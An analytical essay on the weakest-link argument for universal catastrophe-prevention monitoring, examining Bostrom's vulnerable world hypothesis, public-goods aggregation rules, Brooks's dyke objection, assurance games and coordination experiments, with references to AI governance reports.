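# The weakest-link argument for universal coverage in catastrophe prevention

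## The claim that one unmonitored country is enough

The weakest-link argument for universal coverage concerns catastrophes that a few people could cause on purpose. If a small group could one day build a weapon able to kill a large part of humanity, governments would need to watch for anyone building it. The argument's supporters say this monitoring would have to cover every country, because a group could work undisturbed in any country where nobody was watching. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since given their own versions. A system that must cover every country needs either the consent of every government or some means of overriding those that refuse.

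Part of the reasoning comes from the economics of public goods. Economists call a good public when its supplier cannot keep anyone from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. Protection from pandemics is an example, because preventing a pandemic benefits people in every country, including those whose governments did nothing. Countries supply such protection separately, so the total depends on how their efforts combine. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone's protection equals the lowest contribution from any country, and those who demand universal coverage apply this rule to preventing catastrophic attacks.

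Monitoring here means any system for finding people who are preparing an attack and giving the authorities a chance to stop them. It could be background checks on laboratory staff, records of who buys certain equipment, or cameras in every home. Coverage is the share of potential attacks that would be prepared where such a system operates. It can differ greatly from the share of countries that take part. A treaty with 190 members would have poor coverage if most would-be attackers lived in the few countries outside it or could easily move there. A gap is a country or territory where the system does not operate.

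### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. Bostrom credits luck for the fact that nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He adds that a drawn ball cannot be put back. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. He states it more exactly as the claim that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition".

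That condition describes the present world, and it has three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, the world has a limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to make states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake. Third, human motives are diverse. Many people and governments act largely from self-interest, while a small number, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

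Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, roughly 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. He estimates that the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic together killed less than half that share of humanity. He set the threshold well short of extinction because he wanted to know when people would have reason to accept drastic changes such as mass surveillance or a world government, and a disaster on this scale seemed to him reason enough.

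Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types by how the devastation comes about. A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. In Type-2a, powerful actors, usually states, have both the means to cause devastation and an incentive to do so, as they would if a nuclear first strike became safe for the side that launched it. In Type-2b, many people each have an incentive to do something slightly harmful, and the combined harm is devastating. His example is a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than ours. In Type-0, well-meaning people accidentally cause devastation by using a technology with a hidden risk.

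The weakest-link argument applies to Type-1 vulnerabilities. In his severe version of climate change, however, Bostrom writes that it would be tolerable for a few polluters to escape control, because emissions take time to build up and authorities can hold polluters to account afterwards.

### Hundreds of attackers or one group

A gap in monitoring matters far more for some Type-1 vulnerabilities than for others. Bostrom's leading example is "easy nukes", an imagined world in which physicists in the 1930s found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real atomic bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. One person with an easy nuke could destroy one city, which falls far short of devastating civilization. The imagined world is vulnerable because hundreds of people would each destroy a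 city, without needing to coordinate.

Bostrom then supposes that the bomb is harder to build. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people must work for a year to produce one bulky device of a few kilotons. Most cities might well survive, and he doubts that the case reaches his threshold. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a team of the same size and skill also needs a year, but it produces a biological agent, and releasing it at a single point is enough to kill billions. In this case, he thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years. The two tasks are equally difficult and differ only in the harm that one success causes.

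If one country is left unmonitored, attackers there might destroy several cities with easy nukes, but monitoring elsewhere would still limit the number of cities lost. To hit a foreign city, the attackers would also have to get the bomb across a border. With moderately easy bio-doom, one team in the unmonitored country is enough to cause the full catastrophe, with victims all over the world. A case for monitoring every country therefore has to rest on threats like bio-doom.

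### A single state without safeguards

In a short passage on global governance, Bostrom considers a biological black ball so powerful that one malicious use could start a pandemic killing billions. In that case, he writes, it would be "unacceptable if even a single state fails" to install the machinery for continuous surveillance and control of its citizens, or whatever other mechanisms would prevent malicious use "with virtually perfect reliability". He therefore requires every state to prevent malicious use, and surveillance is one way to do so. A state might refuse because it values personal freedom or because its constitution protects privacy. Bostrom compares such a state, even if it is otherwise admirably governed, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, and he thinks other states would have grounds for complaint.

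Bostrom regards the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He lists some dangers of surveillance and world government, including the risk that despots would become safe from rebellion. He does not weigh these dangers, and he warns readers not to take his brevity as a sign that the objections are weak. He claims to have found one reason for stronger policing and governance, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis, but he does not say whether the case for them is stronger overall than the case against.

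Readers have disagreed about how broadly the passage applies. In the blog post *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critic quotes the single-state sentence as Bostrom's response to black-ball technology in general, and as a challenge to political liberty. A commenter on the post objected that Bostrom makes the claim only for a pathogen whose single use could kill billions. The commenter is right about that sentence, but elsewhere in the paper Bostrom says that a *general* capacity to deal with Type-1 black balls would require ubiquitous, real-time, worldwide surveillance. Preparing for every possible black ball is much harder than defending against one particular threat, and many threats milder than the billion-killing pathogen might require far less surveillance.

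Advances in AI have strengthened the argument. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that few people have had both. A person able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology and a promising career to lose. A capable AI model could give a disturbed loner of average knowledge the same ability by guiding them through the process over weeks or months. Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested that language models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Amodei concedes that most violent people may lack the patience or the wish for a biological attack, but he considers this flimsy protection because the motive "only has to materialize once". He adds that full defence may require working even with geopolitical adversaries.

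The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, published *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* in 2025. The report, whose contributors were led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, says that a hole in even one country's regulations could grow into a danger for the whole world. It calls this the "barrel effect", because a barrel holds water only up to its shortest stave.

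### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the argument has five premises and two conclusions:

1. A single successful attack can cause a global catastrophe.
2. Some people would attempt one, and no threat of punishment would deter them.
3. Once they had released the weapon, nothing would stop the harm.
4. These people are already in the gap, or can get there.
5. They can prepare the whole attack there.
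6. So one gap leaves the risk as high as it would be with no monitoring anywhere.
7. So coverage must be universal.

The bio-doom story assumes premise 1, and premise 2 is the apocalyptic residual. In support of premise 3, Amodei argues that biological agents spread on their own, while people must organise detection, vaccination and treatment across large populations, so much of the damage comes before any response. He still wants investment in early detection, air purification and rapid vaccines, and any lives these measures could save count against the premise.

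Premise 4 has some support in present practice. Bostrom notes that countries do not coordinate their vetting of people who handle dangerous pathogens, so bad actors could "shop around" for lax rules, which would be relocation to avoid monitoring. Premise 5 looks less secure given one of Bostrom's own proposals, to have a few closely monitored providers supply synthetic DNA as a service instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. If attackers needed such a provider, and all the providers worked in monitored countries, a team in an unmonitored country could not finish its weapon without exposing itself.

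Step 6 does not follow from the five premises. The premises establish that an attack from the one unmonitored country can succeed, but step 6 compares the risk with that one gap to the risk with no monitoring at all. Those risks would be equal in two situations. In the first, every attacker whom the monitors would have caught could move to the gap without losing time, skill or secrecy. In the second, the attackers already in the gap would be so numerous and capable that they made a catastrophe practically certain by themselves, so catching the others would change nothing. Between these extremes, some attackers move, some stay at home, where the police find them, and some fail at the task. Monitoring elsewhere then lowers the risk even though the gap remains.

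### Some risk, too much risk, or no benefit at all

A gap in monitoring could leave some risk, leave an unacceptable risk, or make all other coverage worthless, and these three conclusions are easily confused. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe over ten years is 40 per cent with no monitoring and 4 per cent when every country but one monitors. Some risk remains, and a 4 per cent chance of billions of deaths is far too high by almost any standard. But monitoring has removed nine tenths of the danger, and a government that dismantled its own system because of a gap elsewhere would be making a terrible mistake. Step 6 requires the other countries' monitoring to be worthless, which would be true only if the chance of catastrophe stayed at 40 per cent.

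In the single-state passage, Bostrom asserts that the remaining risk would be unacceptable, not that the other states' safeguards would achieve nothing. His comparison with a haven for pirates even suggests the opposite, because one lawless harbour does not make other countries' coastguards useless. Elsewhere he says that targeted measures offer partial protection against some black balls, and names background checks in certain laboratories, licences for amateur biologists and stricter checks on the customers of biotechnology suppliers. He thinks such measures might be a prudent start but warns that they cover only some scenarios and may not last.

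Bostrom comes closest to the all-or-nothing view when he discusses changing people's motives. If a single person could devastate the world, he writes, shrinking the apocalyptic residual, the group of people willing to do so, "would do nothing to forestall devastation" unless the number fell to zero. This is the same reasoning as step 6, applied to attackers instead of countries, and it holds only if whoever remains is nearly sure to succeed. Yet on the same page Bostrom suggests that halving the residual might cut Type-1 risk by 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require.

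His figures follow from a short calculation. Suppose that the number of attackers required for devastation is equally likely to fall in each tenfold band (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) up to the number who exist. Halving the number who exist prevents devastation only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one, which is about 0.3 of a band. That removes a tenth of the risk if there are three bands and a twentieth if there are six. Monitoring that stopped 99 of every 100 attackers would also eliminate two bands, which is two thirds of the risk if there are three bands and one third if there are six. Uncertainty about the technology is therefore a reason to value incomplete coverage, even for someone who believes that a single attacker might be enough.

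The barrel comparison blurs the same distinction. Saying that a gap *could* escalate into a global risk means only that some risk remains, whereas lengthening any stave of a barrel but the shortest does not let it hold more water. The World Internet Conference also recommends that major economies take the lead in recognising one another's safety tests for high-risk uses of AI, a step that would achieve nothing by itself if protection worked like a barrel.

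Universal coverage could still be the right goal if step 6 is false. Someone might accept that partial monitoring does a great deal of good but still find the remaining risk unacceptable. That person must weigh the remaining risk against the difficulty and harm of closing the last gap, and the last country may be far harder to bring in than the one before it. If its government will not agree, the others need an institution that can force any state to comply. Bostrom warns that a world government captured by a pernicious ideology might never allow experiments with alternatives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds a reason to expect such a regime to last, because a global government's constitution could survive for an extremely long time without competition from other states and with AI helping to entrench it. Monitoring nearly every country by agreement among independent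 governments does not require such an institution.

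## How countries' separate efforts add up to protection

According to Step 6, one gap in monitoring leaves the risk as high as it would be with no monitoring anywhere. This would be true if protection from catastrophic attacks followed the weakest-link rule, which the economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced in 1983 with the example of Anarchia, an imaginary low-lying island threatened by a rising sea. Each islander decides how high a dyke to build along his own stretch of coast, but water that comes over the lowest stretch floods the whole island. An islander who builds a dyke three metres high while his neighbour builds one metre is no safer than if he had built one metre himself.

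The economist Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, writes the rule as G = min(gᵢ), where gᵢ is the contribution of islander i and G is the protection that everyone receives. Economists call this kind of formula an aggregation rule. Hirshleifer argued that adding contributions together, the usual assumption in the theory of public goods, is only one possible rule. The amount of protection everyone else loses when one islander contributes nothing can be very different under other rules.

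### One set of contributions under different rules

Suppose that four countries contribute 10, 10, 10 and 0 units of effort to a shared defence. For monitoring, a country's contribution is how thoroughly it watches its own territory, so the fourth country's territory goes unwatched. The table shows the resulting protection under each rule and how much one more unit of effort would add.

| Rule | Formula | Protection | One more unit from a country at 10 adds | One more unit from the country at 0 adds |
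|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | G = min(g₁, g₂, g₃, g₄) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Summation | G = g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄ | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Best-shot | G = max(g₁, g₂, g₃, g₄) | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | G = 0.4g₁ + 0.3g₂ + 0.2g₃ + 0.1g₄ | 9 | 0.4, 0.3 or 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Threshold | G = 100 if the contributions total at least 31, otherwise 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Weaker-link, ρ = ½ | G = [¼(√g₁ + √g₂ + √g₃ + √g₄)]² | 5.63 | 0.18 | 1.25 |
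| Weaker-link, ρ = −1 | G = 4 ÷ (1/g₁ + 1/g₂ + 1/g₃ + 1/g₄) | 0 | 0 | 3.08 |

Each rule uses its own scale for protection, so the totals can't be compared across rows. Under the weakest-link rule, the three contributors' effort produces no protection, and doubling it would still produce none, as step 6 requires. Under the summation rule, the fourth country's absence reduces protection only by the amount that country would have added. Under the best-shot rule, its absence doesn't reduce protection, because any one of the three contributors could have supplied all of it alone.

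The weighted sum is useful when some countries matter more than others. Suppose each country either runs a monitoring system or does not, and its weight is the share of potential attacks that would be prepared there. The weighted sum then equals coverage. With the weights in the table, monitoring in three of the four countries gives 90 per cent coverage, because only a tenth of the attacks would come from the fourth.

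Under a threshold rule, contributions provide no protection until their total reaches a certain level, at which point protection is complete. Vaccination works roughly like this, because an outbreak dies out once enough people are immune, even if some never had the vaccine. If the threshold were 30 units, the three contributors would have full protection without the fourth country. If it were 40 and no country could give more than 10, every country would have to give all it could, and any shortfall would waste the other contributions. A threshold can therefore produce the all-or-nothing result in step 6 only if it is at or near the most that all countries together can supply.

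The weaker-link rule is a milder version of the weakest-link rule, which counts only the smallest contribution. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, observe that international problems seldom fit the strict weakest-link or best-shot rule, and they suggest that softened versions might be more relevant. They define the weaker-link rule as one in which an extra unit of effort adds more when it comes from a low contributor than from a high one. In one of their numerical examples, two countries contribute 1 and 0, and each receives a benefit of 2. A second unit from the first country would raise the benefit to 3, while a first unit from the other country would raise it to 4.

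Richard Cornes had proposed more general rules of this sort in 1993. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, study a family of them with a single formula:

G = (β₁g₁^ρ + β₂g₂^ρ + … + βₙgₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The β's are the countries' weights, and ρ (rho) determines how well one country's effort can replace another's. When ρ is 1, the formula is the weighted sum. As ρ falls below 1, low contributions count for more, and the formula approaches the minimum as ρ goes to minus infinity. As ρ rises above 1, high contributions count for more, and the formula approaches the maximum as ρ goes to infinity.

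The last two rows of the table use this formula with equal weights of a quarter, so four contributions of 10 would give protection of 10. With ρ at ½, three countries contributing 10 each would still get more than half that protection if the fourth contributed nothing. The fourth country's first unit would add nearly seven times as much protection as another unit from any of the others, so they would have good reason to want it to contribute.

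With ρ at −1, protection is zero. Cornes and Hartley set the total to zero whenever ρ is negative and anyone contributes nothing, because protection shrinks towards zero as the lowest contribution does. If the fourth country contributed 1 unit, protection would rise to 3.08, but it could not exceed 4 however much the other three contributed. Under a weaker-link rule, then, one country that contributes nothing can still reduce protection to zero. Arce and Sandler describe the rule differently, and say that one country's effort can help even when the other provides nothing.

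So an argument about a gap needs more than the claim that protection is "weaker-link". If ρ is negative, the result depends heavily on whether the country in the gap contributes nothing or only a little. A country outside a monitoring system usually still has police, who sometimes catch people planning murder, and in the last row of the table a contribution of only 1 secures almost a third of the protection that full participation would give.

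### Smallpox, asteroids and emissions

The economist Scott Barrett applied three of the rules to real problems in a commentary for Resources, the magazine of the American research institute Resources for the Future. His best-shot case is an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 25 years. One successful mission to deflect it would save everybody, and a single country would have enough reason to pay for it alone. Greenhouse gas emissions follow the summation rule, because the climate responds to total emissions regardless of where they come from. Barrett's weakest-link case is smallpox eradication, which needed the active cooperation of every country.

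The last endemic case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977. Barrett writes that smallpox would still exist if health workers had failed to isolate the patient and vaccinate the people he had met. Somalia then had a government that could help, but it fell in 1991, and Barrett thinks there is a good chance that eradication would be impossible under such conditions. He cites polio's survival in the borderlands of Afghanistan and Pakistan as one reason the campaign against it has not succeeded.

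Eradication follows the weakest-link rule almost by definition, since it means that no cases remain anywhere, but each country's efforts against smallpox saved lives even before the world reached zero cases. When the campaign began, the disease was killing more than a million people a year, nearly all of them in poor countries. According to Barrett, the rich countries' gain from eradication was that they could stop using a costly and somewhat dangerous vaccine. If the campaign had failed in Somalia, every country would have had to keep vaccinating, but the lives already saved elsewhere would not have been lost.

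The same is true of preventing attacks. Bostrom's standard is virtually perfect reliability in every state, so a single failure anywhere counts as a failure of the whole system. Almost any kind of protection looks like a weakest-link good if no failure is acceptable.

Barrett warns that if only a few countries limit their emissions, industries that burn a lot of carbon will probably shift production to other countries, whose emissions will then rise. If half of what a country cut reappeared abroad, each tonne cut would lower global emissions by only half a tonne. If all of it reappeared, the cuts would achieve nothing, even though emissions follow the summation rule. Similarly, partial monitoring would achieve nothing if every attacker could easily move to an unmonitored country. Step 6 might therefore be true even if the weakest-link rule doesn't apply, so showing that attackers' numbers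 simply add up is not enough to refute it.

In the asteroid case, a second mission is useless only if the first is certain to work, so it would probably be sensible to send both. Arce and Sandler call this softened version of the best-shot rule "better-shot". Their example is polio, for which there were two vaccines, and the second-best still did some good.

Arce and Sandler also class treaty verification, the promotion of nuclear non-proliferation and active measures against transnational terrorism as better-shot goods. These are close to the work needed to prevent a catastrophic attack. A country with excellent satellites and intelligence services may discover a plot in a state that is not looking for one. Applying the weakest-link rule to monitoring assumes that each country can watch only its own territory. However, Arce and Sandler class treaty enforcement, such as efforts against the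 smuggling of endangered species, as weaker-link, and someone would still have to arrest the plotters once another country had found them.

### One wall, several rules

The rule for combining efforts can change even when the physical defence stays the same. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Varian uses the example of a wall around a city. If the chance of a successful defence depends on the wall's overall strength, the builders' efforts add up. If the wall varies in height and the enemy can climb over at the lowest point, only the height at that point matters. If the city has several walls, one inside another, the highest wall determines the outcome. Varian adds that many real systems combine these rules.

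His main interest is the reliability of computer systems. He writes the probability that a system works as P(F(x₁, x₂)), where x₁ and x₂ are the efforts of two people who maintain it. F combines their efforts by sum, minimum or maximum, and P turns the result into a probability. Keeping the two functions separate is helpful because zero combined effort need not make failure certain, since a system that nobody maintains may run for years if nobody attacks it.

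The computer scientists Anderson and Moore give a similar example in *The Economics of Information Security*, in which one city faces different kinds of war. In a siege where each family guards one stretch of the wall, the city is only as safe as its laziest and most cowardly family allows. If single combat between two champions decides the war, the city depends on its best knight. In a war of attrition, everyone's efforts add up. They find similar differences in software, where one careless programmer can introduce a flaw that makes the whole program vulnerable, while testers' efforts to find flaws add up.

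Catastrophe prevention as a whole therefore has no single rule for how countries' efforts combine. For laboratory security, overall protection might be close to the level of the worst-guarded laboratory, because a thief can choose where to steal. If countries pool what they learn about suspicious purchases, their contributions come closer to adding up. If one country develops a vaccine and shares it, protection may depend on the best effort. Anyone who claims that monitoring must be universal has to specify which attack and which defence they mean.

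The choice of rule also determines whether having more participants is an advantage. Varian supposes that participants differ in how costly effort is to them and decide independently how much to make. When efforts add up, the participant with the lowest cost sets the level, so a larger group is more reliable because it is likely to include someone whose cost is very low. Under the weakest-link rule, the participant with the highest cost sets the level, so a larger group is less reliable because it is likely to include someone whose cost is very high. If all participants are identical, their number does not affect reliability under either rule. Anderson and Moore conclude that software companies should employ more testers but fewer and better programmers. A defence that needs about 190 governments is at a disadvantage if the weakest-link rule applies, in addition to the difficulty of persuading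 them to join.

### Brooks's objection

Brooks argues that even Anarchia does not follow the weakest-link rule. He imagines the island as a square with two owners, one holding the western half and the other the eastern half. Suppose a dyke of a given height along one full side costs one unit. Each owner's coast consists of one full side and two half sides, so a dyke along it costs two units, and a dyke around the whole island costs four.

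According to the standard account, the western owner depends entirely on his neighbour. If the eastern owner builds nothing, the sea will come in from the east, so a dyke on the western coast would be a waste of money. The western owner therefore builds nothing either, and the whole island floods.

But the western owner can also build a wall down the middle of the island as well as along his coast, an option Brooks says the literature had completely overlooked. This costs three units instead of two, so he may build a lower dyke than he otherwise would. But it encloses all of his land and keeps him dry whatever his neighbour does. The two men can therefore have different levels of protection, which is impossible if everyone's protection equals the lowest contribution.

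Cooperation is still worthwhile on Brooks's island because it saves the owners from paying for an unnecessary wall, even though each can protect himself alone. Once the western owner has built his middle wall, the eastern owner can use it too and needs only a coastal dyke, which costs two units. Together they have spent five units, when a shared dyke of the same height would have cost four. If the eastern owner had built first and the western owner had then wanted a higher dyke, each would have walled in all of his own land, at a total cost of six units. Brooks also finds that the shared dyke is the worse choice if the eastern owner cares very little about staying dry. The two are then better off in total when the western owner protects only his own land and leaves the rest of the island unprotected.

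Brooks allows that the minimum can matter. If the islanders have built one shared dyke with no wall in the middle, an owner who raises only his own part gains nothing, because the water will come over his neighbour's part. Arce and Sandler reach a compatible conclusion by noting that the terrain of a real island may give some value to a dyke higher than its neighbours.

The other standard examples also fit the rule badly. Brooks points out that Atlantic convoys in the Second World War left ships with engine trouble behind rather than slowing to the speed of the slowest ship, and that the *Queen Mary* made most of the crossing without any escort because she was too fast for the U-boats. In the First World War, armies often lost part of a front without the rest collapsing, although a front is supposedly as strong as its weakest section. The Maginot Line, France's chain of forts along the German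 border, does seem to confirm the rule, since the German army went round it through Belgium. A band is a poor example too, because an audience can still enjoy the drummer when the guitarist is bad.

Engineers did hang bridges from iron and steel chains, so Brooks goes too far in his last example when he dismisses the chain bridge on the ground that nobody built one. The Silver Bridge between West Virginia and Ohio, which hung from such chains, collapsed in 1967 after a single link broke, and 46 people died. A chain is a strict weakest-link system because every link carries the whole load and nothing else can take over when one breaks.

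The middle wall shows that the catastrophe argument is missing a premise, which is that no country can protect itself separately from an attack that began elsewhere, at least not at a price it would be willing to pay. Premise 3, that nothing would stop the harm once the attackers had released the weapon, comes close to this. But to protect itself, a country only has to keep most of the harm away from its own people, as the western owner keeps the water off his own land while the east floods. If some countries could do so, no single figure for G would describe everyone's protection, and universal monitoring would have to compete on cost with separate defences. Whether any country could protect itself this way against a pandemic is a question about biology and public health.

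Anarchia is also a poor model because attackers, unlike the sea, live in particular places, a point Brooks does not discuss. The sea presses against the whole coast at once, so a single breach can flood the island however high the dyke is elsewhere. When a country catches an attacker at home, there is one fewer in the world, though it can't catch those who have already left for a less protected country. The least protected country therefore determines how safe everyone is only to the extent that attackers can all move there.

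### The attacker's side

Supporters of universal coverage often reason from the attackers' point of view, arguing that attackers need to succeed only once while defenders must succeed everywhere. Let aᵢ be 1 if an attack prepared in country i succeeds, and 0 if there is no attack or it fails. The attackers win if max(aᵢ) = 1. The defence in country i holds if 1 − aᵢ = 1, and the world is safe if the minimum of these values is 1. Since min(1 − aᵢ) = 1 − max(aᵢ), a weakest-link problem for the defenders is always a best-shot problem for the attackers.

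Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, model a defender that has to hold every front against an attacker that has to win only one. Even if the defender has an advantage on each front, its payoff is zero when there are many fronts, and it sometimes surrenders without making any effort.

This bleak result does not establish step 6. The payoff is what remains after subtracting the defender's effort, so a payoff of zero means that the benefit of defending does not exceed the effort, not that defending has no effect. The model also has one defender supplying the effort on every front against one attacker able to fight on any of them, whereas would-be attackers in different countries may be unconnected. The equation above describes outcomes once every attack has succeeded or failed. Before then, the defenders care how likely it is that any attack will succeed, and monitoring in three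 countries out of four can change that likelihood.

Defenders may have the advantage within a single plot. The five people in Bostrom's bio-doom story have to obtain their materials, produce the agent and release it, and the plan fails if any stage fails. The weakest-link rule therefore applies to the attackers' own work, and a defender needs to block only one essential stage. The close monitoring of synthetic DNA suppliers that Bostrom describes would take advantage of this. The slogan that attackers need to succeed only once is therefore misleading unless premise 5 holds and attackers can prepare the whole attack in the gap.

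### Which rule AI safety follows

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 report by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and several other institutions, applies each of the three classic rules to a different part of AI safety. Common standards for assessing safety require everyone's combined efforts. Basic safety capabilities and monitoring systems fall under the weakest-link rule, and the report recommends prioritizing them in every jurisdiction where anyone develops or deploys AI. Breakthroughs in areas such as formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, fall under the best-shot rule.

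The report treats the rules as parts of one strategy, to be combined according to what is technically and politically feasible, and does not commit to any of them. It also warns that its many authors do not necessarily agree with every point. One of them, Ó hÉigeartaigh, also helped lead the World Internet Conference report that compared regulation to a barrel. The reason given in the weakest-link passage is that unsafe development anywhere could create risks for everyone, and the passage makes a comparison with disease surveillance, which has to be global because diseases cross borders. Like the barrel comparison, this reasoning supports only the claim that a gap leaves some risk.

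Blomquist and colleagues also mention relocation, but they place it under combined efforts rather than the weakest link. They want broad participation to prevent "regulatory flight", the movement of AI developers to places with less burdensome rules. Barrett found the same problem with carbon-intensive industries, and it arises whether or not protection depends on the country that does the least.

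Other parts of the report fit a weighted sum better than any of the three classic rules. The report states that most of the risks may originate in a handful of countries, and that wide cooperation must not weaken the accountability of the leading developers and states. If the weights were those in the table, an improvement in the most important country would do four times as much good as an equal improvement in the least important one, so governments with limited time would have reason to start with the most important country.

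## Whether countries would join if the lowest effort decided the result

Suppose the weakest-link rule did apply to monitoring, so that no country gained any protection unless every country took part. Someone would need the power to force countries to join only if some would otherwise stay out, and the rule gives countries an unusually good reason to join. A country might still stay out because it doubts the others will do their part, can't afford to join, objects to monitoring, or hopes the others will pay for its consent, and force is a poor way to deal with some of these reasons.

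### The assurance game

Brooks reproduces a two-player game from a 1998 textbook by Jack and David Hirshleifer. Each player decides whether to contribute to a shared defence without knowing what the other will do. Contributing costs 1. If both contribute, each receives a benefit of 2; otherwise neither receives anything. The table gives country A's gain after costs, followed by country B's.

| | B contributes | B stays out |
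|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| A stays out | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

If A expects B to contribute, A should contribute too, because 1 is better than 0. If A expects B to stay out, A would lose 1 by contributing. B faces the same choice. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, in which either both players contribute or neither does. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing course alone. In a third equilibrium, each player contributes with a probability of one half. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each player will contribute if assured that the other will.

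Free riding is a different problem, which can arise when efforts add up. Suppose there are two countries, and each contribution costs the contributor 1 and gives both countries a benefit of 0.8. If both contribute, each gains 0.6. But a country that leaves the work to the other gains 0.8, and one that contributes alone loses 0.2, so each does better by staying out whatever the other does. Assurance that the other will contribute would not help. In the Hirshleifers' game nobody can free ride, because there is no defence until everyone has contributed.

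This is a problem for anyone who wants to force countries to join to stop them free riding. A country can free ride on a monitoring system only if it is protected while staying outside, and according to step 6, an incomplete system protects no one. Arce and Sandler show how free riding returns once the lowest effort no longer fully decides the result. In one of their "weaker-link" examples, a unit of effort costs 2. If both players supply a unit, each has a net gain of 2, but if only one does, that player gains 1 and the other gains 3. Each would rather leave the job to the other, but would do it alone if otherwise nobody would.

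Under the strict rule, the more players there are, the more reason each has to doubt that all the others will contribute. In the two-player game, A should contribute if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. With 190 countries and the same payoffs, A should contribute only if it thinks it more likely than not that all 189 others will. If A treats their decisions as independent, it has to be about 99.6 per cent sure of each country. A government that wanted the system to succeed might stay out because it lacked that confidence.

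Countries would be more likely to join if they could see one another's choices. If A contributes first and B sees this, B gains 1 by contributing and 0 by not contributing, so B contributes. A can count on this when deciding whether to contribute. The same reasoning applies to a longer sequence of countries, provided that each gains by completing the system.

### Experiments with students

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested how people behave under the weakest-link, summation and best-shot rules. Theory predicts the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. The results strongly confirmed this when players moved in turn, but when they submitted sealed bids simultaneously, they moved only partway towards the theoretically recommended choices.

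Large groups can do much worse, as van Huyck, Battalio and Beil showed in an experiment reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for every unit of his own. Each player earned $1.30 a round if everybody chose 7, and 70 cents if everybody chose 1. A player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. The players could not talk, and in most sessions the experimenters announced only the lowest effort after each round.

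The groups moved towards the worst equilibrium. Crawford (1991) reports in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* that 72 per cent of the players had dropped to an effort of 1 within ten rounds. When the experimenters then made effort free for some of the groups, 84 per cent of players immediately chose 7, and 96 per cent had reached it by the fifth round. Effort collapsed again when the experimenters restored the charge. The students understood that everyone would earn the most if all chose high effort, but they would not risk it when a single cautious player could cost them money.

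Some of these students later played the same game in pairs. Among those who kept the same partner, 90 per cent reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds, while those who changed partners every round showed no clear trend. Part of the difference between pairs and larger groups comes from the number of people each player must rely on. A player choosing between 7 and 1 does better on average with 7 if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above 50 per cent. That requires just over 50 per cent confidence in a single partner, but about 95 per cent confidence in each of 14 others.

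*When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006) reviews the experiments that followed. Other researchers reproduced the collapse in groups of 6 to 14, but they found many ways to prevent it. Groups did better when effort cost less, when high effort paid more, when players could talk beforehand, and when a successful small group took in new members who knew its history. Devetag and Ortmann conclude that failure to coordinate is probably the exception both in the laboratory and outside it. Their evidence for the claim about the outside world is thin, since they say that researchers have given little attention to whether these results hold outside the laboratory.

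Slow growth would not work for a treaty if step 6 were true, though it seems a natural model. In the laboratory, a group of two gets the full reward of its own efforts, so it can show the third member a success. Under the strict rule, the lowest effort among all countries would decide the result, so a few countries that monitored their own territory would have no such success to show.

These players all knew exactly how much effort each reward required, but governments do not know how thorough monitoring must be to stop a catastrophic attack. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) studied this kind of uncertainty in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, with 580 students in Vienna in groups of ten. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. Every contributed token paid each group member five cents. It cost the contributor ten cents for each of the first ten tokens and fifty cents for each one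 after that. If the group missed a threshold, every member lost €15.

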